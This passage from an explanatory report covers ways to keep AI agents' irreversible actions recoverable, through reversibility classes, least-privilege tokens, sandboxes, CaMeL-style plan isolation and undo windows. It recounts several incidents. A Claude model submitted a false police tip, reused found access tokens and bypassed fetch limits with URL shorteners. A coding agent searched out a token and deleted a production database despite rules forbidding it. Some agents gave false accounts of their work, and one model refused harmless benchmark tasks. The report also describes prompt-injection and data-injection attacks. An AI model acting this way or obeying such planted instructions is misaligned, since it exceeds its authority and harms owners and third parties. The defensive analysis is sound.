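The boundary is less clear when a disclosure is only a by-product. If editing an order triggers an automatic email to the customer, Waghmare and Sufi classify the call by the edit and ignore the email. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every possible notification may assign a higher class. A shop should probably count the email whenever it repeats text the agent wrote, because an attacker could use the edit to send a message.

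### The shop agent's tools

The five classes apply to the support agent as follows.

| Tool call | Usual class | What that class depends on | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages | R0 | The text stays inside the shop's systems | R4 if the call passes data to an outsider |
| Look up an order | R0 | The same | R4 if the call passes data to an outsider |
| Edit a record | R1 | The shop saved the old value and can write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the new one | R2 if the shop can replace a misdirected parcel; R3 if a customer loses access; R4 if the old value is gone for good |
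| Issue a refund | R2 | The amount is under a fixed cap and the shop bears the loss | R3 or R4, depending on whether anyone could recover the money |
| Send an email | R4 | Nothing, because delivery to an outsider is disclosure | R4 |

The agent's chat replies also belong in R4, although they involve no tool. Reading is R0 on its own, but it gives the agent data it could leak. Waghmare and Sufi provide an optional guard that treats outgoing calls more strictly once the agent has read data.

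### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them.

| Class | Tools in the registry | Share | Sufi's rating matched the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
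| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

Most tools only read data. Of the 203 that have some effect, 115 (57 percent) are irreversible. The case for limiting agents depends on classes R1 and R2, but few tools fall into them.

Sufi's ratings matched only 75 of the 148 labels. This overstates the disagreement across the registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but relatively few of the much more common R0 tools. If the match rates in the table held for all 536 tools, about 74 percent of the labels would match. Agreement was worst for the 31 tools labelled restorable, where it matters most. Sufi accepted one of these labels and moved the other 30 tools to a higher class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

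The review can't show which labels are right, because Sufi co-created the classes and, for 139 of the 148 ratings, simply approved batches of proposals from an AI system. Waghmare and Sufi recommend a test with several independent reviewers, which would be more informative.

The protocol also lets developers attach safety hints that mark a tool as read-only, destructive or open to the outside world, but users are not meant to rely on these hints unless they trust the source. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints to their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare them with the registry. The two classes differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. Ten tools that the registry labels irreversible were marked read-only.

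Part of the mismatch arises because the hints can't indicate that an action is compensable. They also omit who can reverse the action and for how long. If an organisation required approval from R2 upwards, switching from the registry to the hints would remove the approval requirement from 20 tools and add it to 41 others. The registry is itself a draft, so these figures measure how often the two sources disagree but don't show which is wrong.

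### Shares of tools and shares of calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a much lower figure for irreversible actions. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which developers use to access its models, 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible. The paper's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

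The registry figure counts each tool once, however often agents use it, while the API sample figure counts calls. Suppose the shop's agent answers mostly by chat, and in 100 tool calls it reads messages 60 times, looks up orders 30 times, edits six records, issues three refunds and sends one email. Only the email tool is irreversible, so it makes up 20 percent of the agent's five tools but 1 percent of its calls.

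This difference causes a problem in Zhai and colleagues' theory. They define a reversibility ratio as the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and use it to set a minimum for the number of actions in a run that are neither. The minimum may not hold if an agent uses its irreversible, non-idempotent tools less often than the others, as the shop's agent does.

The mix of work in Anthropic's sample also affects the results. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit files many times in a single task. Sampling by call gives these long tasks more weight than a short task that ends with one payment.

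Anthropic had Claude classify the calls. Staff checked the classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from inspecting customers' data by hand. Claude saw each call with its context but could not reliably tell real use from a test. It often could not know whether a backup existed or who would read a message, and the correct classification depends on both, so the true share could be higher or lower than 0.8 percent.

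Even if the 0.8 percent figure is correct, the risk is not negligible over a long task. If calls were independent, a task with 100 of them would have about a 55 percent chance of including at least one irreversible call. In practice such calls probably cluster in certain deployments, so many tasks would have none and others several. The figure also describes ordinary use, while an attacker would deliberately seek out the rare harmful call.

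### The value of waiting

Economists argue that irreversible actions warrant extra caution even when the decision-maker is not averse to risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, and Claude Henry developed the idea in the same year. The OECD defines the resulting quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later discussed how it relates to a similar option value in the theory of business investment.

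For example, suppose somebody writes to the shop from a new address and asks for a customer's invoice history. There is a 5 percent chance that the writer is an impostor. Helping the real customer is worth $10 to the shop, while sending the history to an impostor costs $150. If the agent sends it at once, the expected value is

0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $150 = $2.00

The result is positive, so a shop that compared only sending with refusing would send the history. Suppose the shop can instead spend a day confirming the request through the customer's old address, and the delay reduces the value of helping to $8. The shop will then help the real customer and refuse the impostor, so waiting is worth 0.95 × $8 = $7.60. If the shop waited a day but learned nothing, sending the history would be worth $7.60 − $7.50 = $0.10. The quasi-option value is the difference between these two amounts, $7.50.

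A request to change an account setting has the same 5 percent chance of fraud, and a fraudulent change would do the same $150 of harm if it stood. But the shop can reverse this change completely for $3 when the check comes back the next day. Acting at once is now worth 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $3 = $9.35, which is more than the $7.60 from waiting. The agent should therefore make the change immediately but delay the invoices.

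The argument doesn't justify delaying every irreversible action. With these numbers, waiting for the check is better only if the chance of fraud is above 2/152, or about 1.3 percent, because below that the harm to honest customers from the delay outweighs the benefit. Waiting also has no quasi-option value if the shop learns nothing in the meantime, for instance because nobody looks at the request.

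### Severity

A reversible action can do more harm than an irreversible one. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's order table on its busiest Saturday. The shop restores every row from a backup by Sunday evening, but it has lost $40,000 in sales. Another agent tells a stranger that someone else's parcel left on Tuesday. Nobody can undo that disclosure, but it probably harms no one.

One reply is that the deletion was never fully reversible, since the backup restored the table but not the lost sales. Waghmare and Sufi would put the loss of service in R3, which already requires approval. That answers part of the objection, but the class doesn't show whether the outage cost $40 or $40,000. They say explicitly that reversibility does not replace severity, and that even a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

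Relative reachability partly accounts for the size of the damage, because it penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. However, it gives every state equal weight, so an agent could receive a larger penalty for making a thousand trivial arrangements of the furniture unreachable than for making a single state people cared about unreachable.

A shop therefore has to judge severity separately, and may loosen or tighten a limit as a result. Under the default policy for R4, a support agent could not answer any customer without a person's approval. The shop could reasonably authorise some messages in advance, such as a fixed dispatch notice to the address on the order, because they can do little harm. It should also require approval for some restorable actions, such as an edit that changes ten thousand records at once.

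## Least privilege: deciding which actions an agent can reach

The surest way to keep an agent from taking an irreversible action is to deny it the means. Least privilege means giving an agent only the authority its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, so that an accident or a break-in does less damage. They also wanted systems to refuse access unless someone had granted it. If a designer forgets a rule in such a system, it blocks a legitimate request and someone soon complains, whereas the same mistake can go unnoticed for years in a system that allows anything not forbidden.

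### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", which David C applies to language models, comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that let each user name a file for debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing file. When one user named that file for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

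Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority: the user's permission to write the user's files and its own permission to write in the system directory. The compiler could not specify which one it was using. Adding rules about who could open which file did not help much, because each exception created holes in programs that had been secure and each restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions, they needed fourteen logical operators.

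His solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" proving that its holder may use a particular object. The compiler holds a ticket for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging file. A user who has no ticket for the billing file can't pass one on, even if they know the file's name.

A support agent that holds its owner's credentials is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a customer asks about order 1043, which belongs to somebody else. The database checks the shop's credential, which covers every order, rather than the customer's permissions, and returns a stranger's address. With capabilities, the shop's software would give the lookup tool a token for only the logged-in customer's orders. The agent could still request order 1043, but the database would refuse. However, an impostor who logged in with the customer's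 password would receive the same token.

### Rules in the prompt and limits in code

The shop could instead write in the agent's instructions that customers may see only their own orders. That makes the model less likely to request other customers' orders, but the token blocks such a request if the model makes it anyway. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, advise companies to filter records by the user's permissions before the results reach the model. Filtering also protects the agent's chat replies, which restrictions on tools don't cover, because the model can't repeat an address it never received.

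Code can check a model's proposal only against something definite. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of an email that says to wire a supplier "their balance". A model has to interpret the sentence and propose an amount, but ordinary code can then compare that amount with the balance in the company's accounts, ignoring any figure in the email. Other decisions, such as whether an email is a scam, have no such check and are left to the model's judgement. For these, the article recommends limiting the consequences of a wrong answer by making actions reversible and having people review them.

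### From the tool list to the network

The shop can place limits at several points between the model's request and the outside world.

| Limit | How it works at the shop | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The software runs the five listed tools and rejects every other call | Misuse the five tools |
| Check on arguments | Emails about an order go only to the address on file | Give a false reason for a permitted call |
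| Scoped credential | The lookup token covers one customer's orders | Misuse that customer's data |
| Short-lived token | The token expires when the conversation ends | Act during the conversation |
| File sandbox | The program that opens attachments can read only the attachment | Damage or misread that file |
| Network allow-list | The agent's computer can connect only to the courier and the payment company | Send data through those two companies |

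Rittenhouse and Johnson call the first of these, denying tool calls by default, the most critical pattern for securing agents. A list of forbidden tools goes out of date whenever a supplier adds a tool to a connected service. A list of permitted tools keeps the new tool unavailable until somebody at the shop approves it.

Credentials should match the environment as well as the task. An agent that tests a change to the shop's website needs a login for the test copy and none for the live database. If one token opens both, a mistake in testing can destroy real orders. An over-broad token let an agent delete the production database of the software company PocketOS. Expiry mainly protects against theft, because a stolen token stops working once it expires. It does little against a manipulated agent, which can misuse the token within seconds of receiving it.

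A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. It matters most for agents that write and run code, because a single permission to run code covers almost anything the code might do. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* describes an attack on such an agent, in which a stranger submits code to a project with a comment telling AI reviewers to upload the user's private login key to an outside site. Restoring the project from a saved copy wouldn't retrieve the key. A permission prompt would show the upload command to the user, who might approve it without reading it. A file sandbox stops the agent from reading the key, which is outside the project folder, and a network sandbox stops it from contacting the attacker's site. Either sandbox would be enough here, but using both protects the user if one has a gap.

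Allow-lists of destinations can have unnoticed gaps. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. They planted instructions in the description field of a sales-enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it sent customer data to an outside server whose domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. According to the O'Reilly article, the domain's registration had expired and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. An allow-list therefore needs regular checks of who controls each address.

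### Agents with open network access

Anthropic ran several agents on the open internet in 2026 without tight limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Nobody had manipulated the models. Most cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

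Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention ordinary forms.

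A list of forbidden actions can omit one that matters. A browsing tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the false tip despite the omission. The submission did little harm because the police website's filter marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model submitted the tip on July 18 and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, so if the tip had been forwarded, it would have been too late to withdraw it before an investigator read it.

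A read-only browsing tool might not have stopped the other cases. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. In another project, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the agency's fee. Those requests fetched data, much as an ordinary page visit does. Claude models also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. A shortened link hides its destination, so a network limit has to check both the address the model supplies and the final destination of each request.

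Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. They arose in evaluations and internal work, so they don't show how often a shop's agent would do something similar. Some related tests had worse results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

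Limits in code can fail too, usually because someone misconfigured them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems after being told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company reviewed its recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but did find misconfigurations that models had used. Before running an agent in a sandbox, a team can easily test for this kind of error by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside it.

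After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A support agent can't work offline, but it may need to reach only two or three destinations.

### Stopping disclosure

Access limits matter most for secrets. A shop can restore an edited record or absorb the cost of a wrong refund, but it can't make a disclosed address secret again. The shop needs what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data.

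Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of 2025 is a quick way to find agents that lack least privilege. The three elements are access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and the ability to send information to outsiders. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find a secret and send it out. Removing any one element prevents this attack. The task often makes one of them unavoidable, as the UT Austin slides point out, so the designer has to remove another.

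The shop's agent has all three, and it can't stop reading strangers' messages. It can give up most of its access to private data by using a token for one customer's orders, so that an attacker can steal only that customer's data. It can also give up most of its outside communication by sending emails only to addresses on file. If an attacker plants instructions in a product review and the agent reads them while helping a customer, it can then disclose only that customer's order, and only to that customer. The chat window and any web links the agent opens need similar restrictions, or an attacker could use them to get data out.

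Meta turned the idea into a design rule in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. An agent working without supervision may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as refunds and deletions. An agent that needs all three requires human supervision or another reliable check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the underlying idea in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* as a temporary measure for higher-risk uses while research on prompt injection matures, and warns that it makes agents less useful.

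Both rules work well for finding routes by which data could be stolen, but much less well for finding other irreversible actions, so neither makes an agent safe in every respect. Suppose a shop has an agent that reads public reviews and posts replies under the shop's name, with no access to customer data. It has only two of Meta's properties, yet an attacker could get it to publish something libellous, and deleting the reply would not make readers forget it.

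OpenAI's Safe Url checks outgoing web requests for conversation data. The company applies it to page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent. According to OpenAI, most known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail before reaching this check because the model refuses, and Safe Url is meant to catch the rest. The company gives no figures for how often it misses a leak.

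The Frontier Model Forum describes a safeguard that lets an agent automatically open only addresses already in a public index. An attacker usually steals data through a link by having the agent add the secret to the end of an address, and an address made up during the conversation won't be in the index. The safeguard therefore doesn't need to recognise the secret. An attacker might still publish one page for each letter of the alphabet and have the agent spell out a password by visiting them in order. That is slower and easier to spot, and limiting the number of automatic visits would slow it further.

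Organisations can also restrict what an agent reads. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* announces a setting that stops Claude from reading documents and emails carrying labels the organisation has blocked. The setting is best-effort and depends on staff labelling documents correctly, so it would be a poor substitute for giving the agent a credential that can't open them.

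### Fixing the plan before reading the email

The limits described so far restrict an agent's actions regardless of what prompted them. Other designs restrict how untrusted text can influence the agent's choices. Willison proposed the basic pattern, in which one model plans the work and has access to tools but never receives untrusted text, while a second model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

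CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on this. The planning model writes the whole task as a short Python program, which a special interpreter runs (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

Suppose an employee tells the shop's agent to answer the latest email about order 1042, in which the customer asks when the parcel will arrive. The planning model sees that instruction and the descriptions of the tools. In simplified form, it might write this:

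```
order = look_up_order(1042)
email = read_latest_message(order.customer)
reply = reading_model("Answer the delivery question",
                      email, order.delivery_date)
send_email(to=order.address_on_file, text=reply)
```

Now suppose the email contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to send the shop's customer list to an outside address. The interpreter looks up the order, fetches the email and passes it to the reading model. The instruction may well fool that model, but the model can only return text. No line of the program fetches the customer list, and the only email it sends goes to the address on file, so the attacker can only spoil the reply.

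The outcome changes if the employee adds that the reply should go wherever the customer asks. The program must then take the address from the email, so an attacker who wrote the email can choose it. A fixed plan doesn't prevent this, because the plan already includes sending the reply. The policy can prevent it with a rule that order data may go only to the address on file. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted email and that the reply contains data from the order, so the rule will block the call.

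This worked because a trusted employee gave the instruction. In a live chat, the request comes from the customer, and if the shop passes it to the planning model as an instruction, a dishonest customer helps write the plan. The shop could instead write its own plans for delivery questions, returns and refunds and let the customer's message select one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, where untrusted data can choose between paths already in the plan but can't add a new one. A customer who falsely claims that a speaker is broken will still choose the refund path. CaMeL addresses hidden commands and misdirected data, so the shop has to handle false claims by other means.

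FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), allows more flexible planning. The planner can choose each step as results come in, while the software labels data by whether its source is trusted and who may see it. FIDES can hide an untrusted result behind a variable name, so the planner can pass it along without reading it. If the planner needs to read the result, the untrusted label spreads to the planner's subsequent actions, and a policy can block any that are sensitive.

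### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through prompt injection. The 2025 results were encouraging but are now old. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reported a "modest loss in utility" for FIDES, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarised CaMeL as eliminating nearly all attacks with comparable task performance.

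Peters-Gill and colleagues published newer results in October 2026. They tested five models on AgentDojo without attacks, then built MultiAgentDojo, a version in which a coordinating agent delegates the same tasks to specialised agents. Each attack rate below comes from 949 attempts on MultiAgentDojo. The last column shows results for multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL to groups of agents.

| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack or defence | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
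|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 22.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference to two older models. The test can't show any benefit for GPT-5.5, since every attack on it failed even without CaMeL. Few attacks on Flash Lite succeeded, probably because it completes fewer than a quarter of its ordinary tasks and would often fail at the attacker's too. Fable 5 lost points by refusing harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised that the benchmark was built around attacks.

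The attacks are also fixed, and newer models mostly resist them. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a defence called PIGuard cut that rate to zero, though the model then completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Attacks that AutoDojo generated still got past PIGuard 8.2 percent of the time overall and 13.2 percent of the time on banking tasks. A zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weaker evidence in 2026 than it was a year earlier. The case for CaMeL depends more on its mechanism, which should block an injected command however persuasive it is.

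On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One cause is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's results before it has seen any, so the researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format. They ran CaMeL without any policies on data, to test the fixed plan alone. A shop that added the rule about addresses would gain protection that this experiment did not measure, but its agent might complete even fewer tasks.

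*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows why those policies matter by testing attacks that plant false data and give no instructions. At the shop, an attacker might send an email containing a fake but official-looking order record with the wrong refund destination. Without a defence, 49.1 percent of the attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. A filter trained to recognise prompt injections detected none of the 108 attack texts. CaMeL with ordinary policies reduced the success rate to 23.1 percent, and a strict version reduced it to zero.

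The strict version also tracks indirect influence. If a program issues a refund only when an email mentions damage, the email determines whether the money moves, even if the amount and destination come from the shop's own records. Blocking every action influenced this way would also block most honest refunds, since a customer's message normally triggers them. The paper acknowledges that complete policies are much harder to define in real settings than in a benchmark.

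Command-line agents may be harder to protect in this way. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's principle and Progent, a system of fine-grained privileges, to such agents. In tests on five models, neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut task completion by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models with usable data. The results apply only to these adaptations, which left out much of the original CaMeL, but they suggest that checking commands is a poor replacement for narrow tools, probably because one command can do many different things.

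### When agents instruct other agents

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetched the applicants from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planning model never saw that text, but its program copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into a message to the third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent treated the whole message as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outside address.

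Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for every successful attack on CaMeL in their MultiAgentDojo tests. Multi-CaMeL prevents it by splitting each message between agents into an instruction, which goes to the receiving agent's planning model, and data from tools, which travels in variables that the planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. This lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. A shop whose support agent passes work to a separate email agent would need something similar, even if it had secured both agents individually.

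### Agents whose needs nobody can list

Least privilege is easiest when the job is narrow, as it is for the shop, which knows that its support agent needs five tools. The O'Reilly article objects that people increasingly use general agents, which might summarise a file, write code, run it and query company data in one session. Nobody can list in advance the permissions such an agent will need. Granting everything it might need leaves it almost unrestricted, while granting less means it keeps failing at the work people bought it for.

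Attacks also work best on open-ended tasks. *AutoDojo* sorted AgentDojo's banking tasks by how much the user left to the agent. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, generated attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9 percent when the user specified the task fully. The users who would find tight limits most annoying therefore probably need them most.

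One response is to grant permission for each action instead of giving the agent standing authority. In the O'Reilly article's design, the agent has no dangerous credentials of its own. It requests access for one action, code checks the request against a policy, and the credential exists only while the action runs. Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to clear the backlog of returns. The agent can begin with permission to read the returns queue. When it needs to edit order 1042, it requests a token for that order that expires after the edit. A request to export the customer list would fail because clearing returns doesn't require that export.

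The designer no longer has to predict every task but still has to write a policy defining which requests are reasonable for each kind of task. Requests outside the policy go to a person, who may be unavailable. A manipulated agent can also make requests, giving a plausible reason that the attacker supplied. The decision should therefore depend on the action, its target, and what the employee originally asked for, and give little weight to the agent's own explanation.

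Temporary authority works poorly for recurring tasks. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. If its access expires after each task, the user has to renew it every morning, which defeats much of the purpose of automating the work. Users who tire of this may set broad allow-rules that restore the standing authority. A narrower permanent permission would be a reasonable compromise. The agent could keep the right to add calendar entries but not to invite outsiders, because an invitation also sends them a message.

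Another approach is to let the agent act freely in a place where it can do little harm. A coding agent can write, run and delete whatever it likes in a sandbox that holds a copy of the project, no credentials and no network connection. Nobody has to predict which actions it will need there, and a person or a narrow tool can examine the result before it leaves the sandbox. Some developers offer a similar option for browsing agents, a "logged out" mode in which the agent can use websites but not the user's accounts. This approach works well for analysis and programming. It helps much less when an agent has to book a flight or answer a customer, because those tasks require it to affect the outside world.

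## Delays, staging and undo: making harmful actions recoverable

A support agent needs some tools whose effects are hard to reverse, such as the ability to email customers. The shop can't remove these tools, but it can often change how they work so that staff have the time or the means to correct a harmful action. The four main ways are to stage an action for review, delay it, save the prior state, and plan a counter-action.

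### Four ways to make an action recoverable

In staging, the agent prepares a change and somebody else puts it into effect. The blogger miclchen's post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* proposes a software layer that turns an agent's emails into drafts, its calendar events into tentative ones and its chat messages into a queue for review. The shop's agent could write forty replies overnight, and a clerk could send them in the morning. Staging suits email well because a draft discloses nothing to outsiders. But customers wait longer, the clerk may approve a bad draft, and miclchen estimates that checking 20 routine actions takes two to five minutes. If the agent treats a queued email as sent, it may also write a follow-up about a message the customer never received.

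*Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that work in transactions, sets conditions for releasing staged work. The changes must fit the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. The local data must have a recovery point, and all external effects, such as emails and payments, must still be on hold. Once the software releases these effects, it cannot roll them back and can only log them or try to compensate for them.

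Under a delay, the action goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Gmail, for example, gives the sender 30 seconds to take back an email. Soft deletion works similarly, hiding the data at once but erasing it later. Delays need less attention than staging, but they protect the shop only if somebody looks in time. A person who spots a typo can act within 30 seconds, but a shop that checks its agent's outbox once a day would miss that window. Soft deletion can also do harm before anyone reverses it, since a shop can't trade while its order table is hidden.

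Saving the prior state in a snapshot or version history lets the agent act immediately, but restoring that state loses any changes made since the save. If a shop takes a snapshot at 03:00 and the agent corrupts the order table at 17:00, restoring the snapshot loses fourteen hours of orders. Restoring a snapshot also can't undo a leak of information.

Compensation is a planned action that counteracts an earlier one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, the standard method for databases, in 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each an operation that undoes its effects. If a saga completes steps *T*₁ and *T*₂ but fails at *T*₃, the software runs the compensation *C*₂ and then *C*₁. Suppose the shop's agent creates a replacement order and reserves a speaker, but can't book a courier. The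 software releases the speaker and then cancels the order.

The customer may already have received a confirmation, and other steps may carry a cancellation fee. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's step may require coordination with the others. Sagas also have a weakness under attack, because compensation normally starts when a step fails. A refund to a fraudster goes through without an error, so somebody has to recognise the fraud before the software will undo anything.

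### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to run their bookings. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.

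The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent sent a single deletion request to Railway's API. The deletion required no confirmation and took nine seconds.

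Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

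Crane announced on April 27 that the data had been recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of every volume, whether or not the customer has set up any. The recovered data apparently came from these. The agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their accounts.

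Railway already had an undo feature that would have prevented the crisis. A person who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Scripts had always relied on the API to act without delay, and the agent used it in the same way. After the incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour window and delayed the deletion of backups too.

Nobody manipulated this agent, but an attacker who talked an agent into sending the same request would have done the same damage. The new delay window would now let the victim undo the deletion. The delay has to apply to the deletion itself, whichever route the request takes, because a confused agent or an attacker may use a route without safeguards.

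An agent could still destroy data in other ways. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's forum, a customer called docrocket-mad reported losing a business's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The customer had no backups, cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for the same recovery. According to the reply marked as the solution, PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, which Railway guards against, whereas here the volume was intact and the database had executed a valid command. An attacker who could choose would use the database command. An attacker could also copy the customer records before deleting them, and a backup would not undo the copying.

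### What 290 failure reports show

PocketOS got its data back, but many others have not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set and then reviewed its work.

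Of the reports of harm and attacks that made the outcome clear, 40 percent described damage that nobody could fully repair. In another 29 percent, the damage took substantial work to repair, such as restoring from backups, and in 31 percent it was easy to fix. Overwriting was the most common kind of misuse, at 44 percent, followed by deletion at 39 percent and leaked secrets at 17 percent. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42 percent of reports, so a backup of the project alone would often have missed it.

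These percentages cover only the incidents people chose to report. People rarely report a bad edit they fixed in ten seconds, so the true share of permanent losses is probably much lower. The sample is more useful for learning how recovery fails. In 68 percent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11 percent it gave a false account. An agent's own summary is therefore a poor way to find out that something needs undoing.

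Zhong and colleagues counted prompt injection as a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports, and a wrong action by the model as a cause in 130. So most of what is known about recovering from harm caused by agents comes from accidents.

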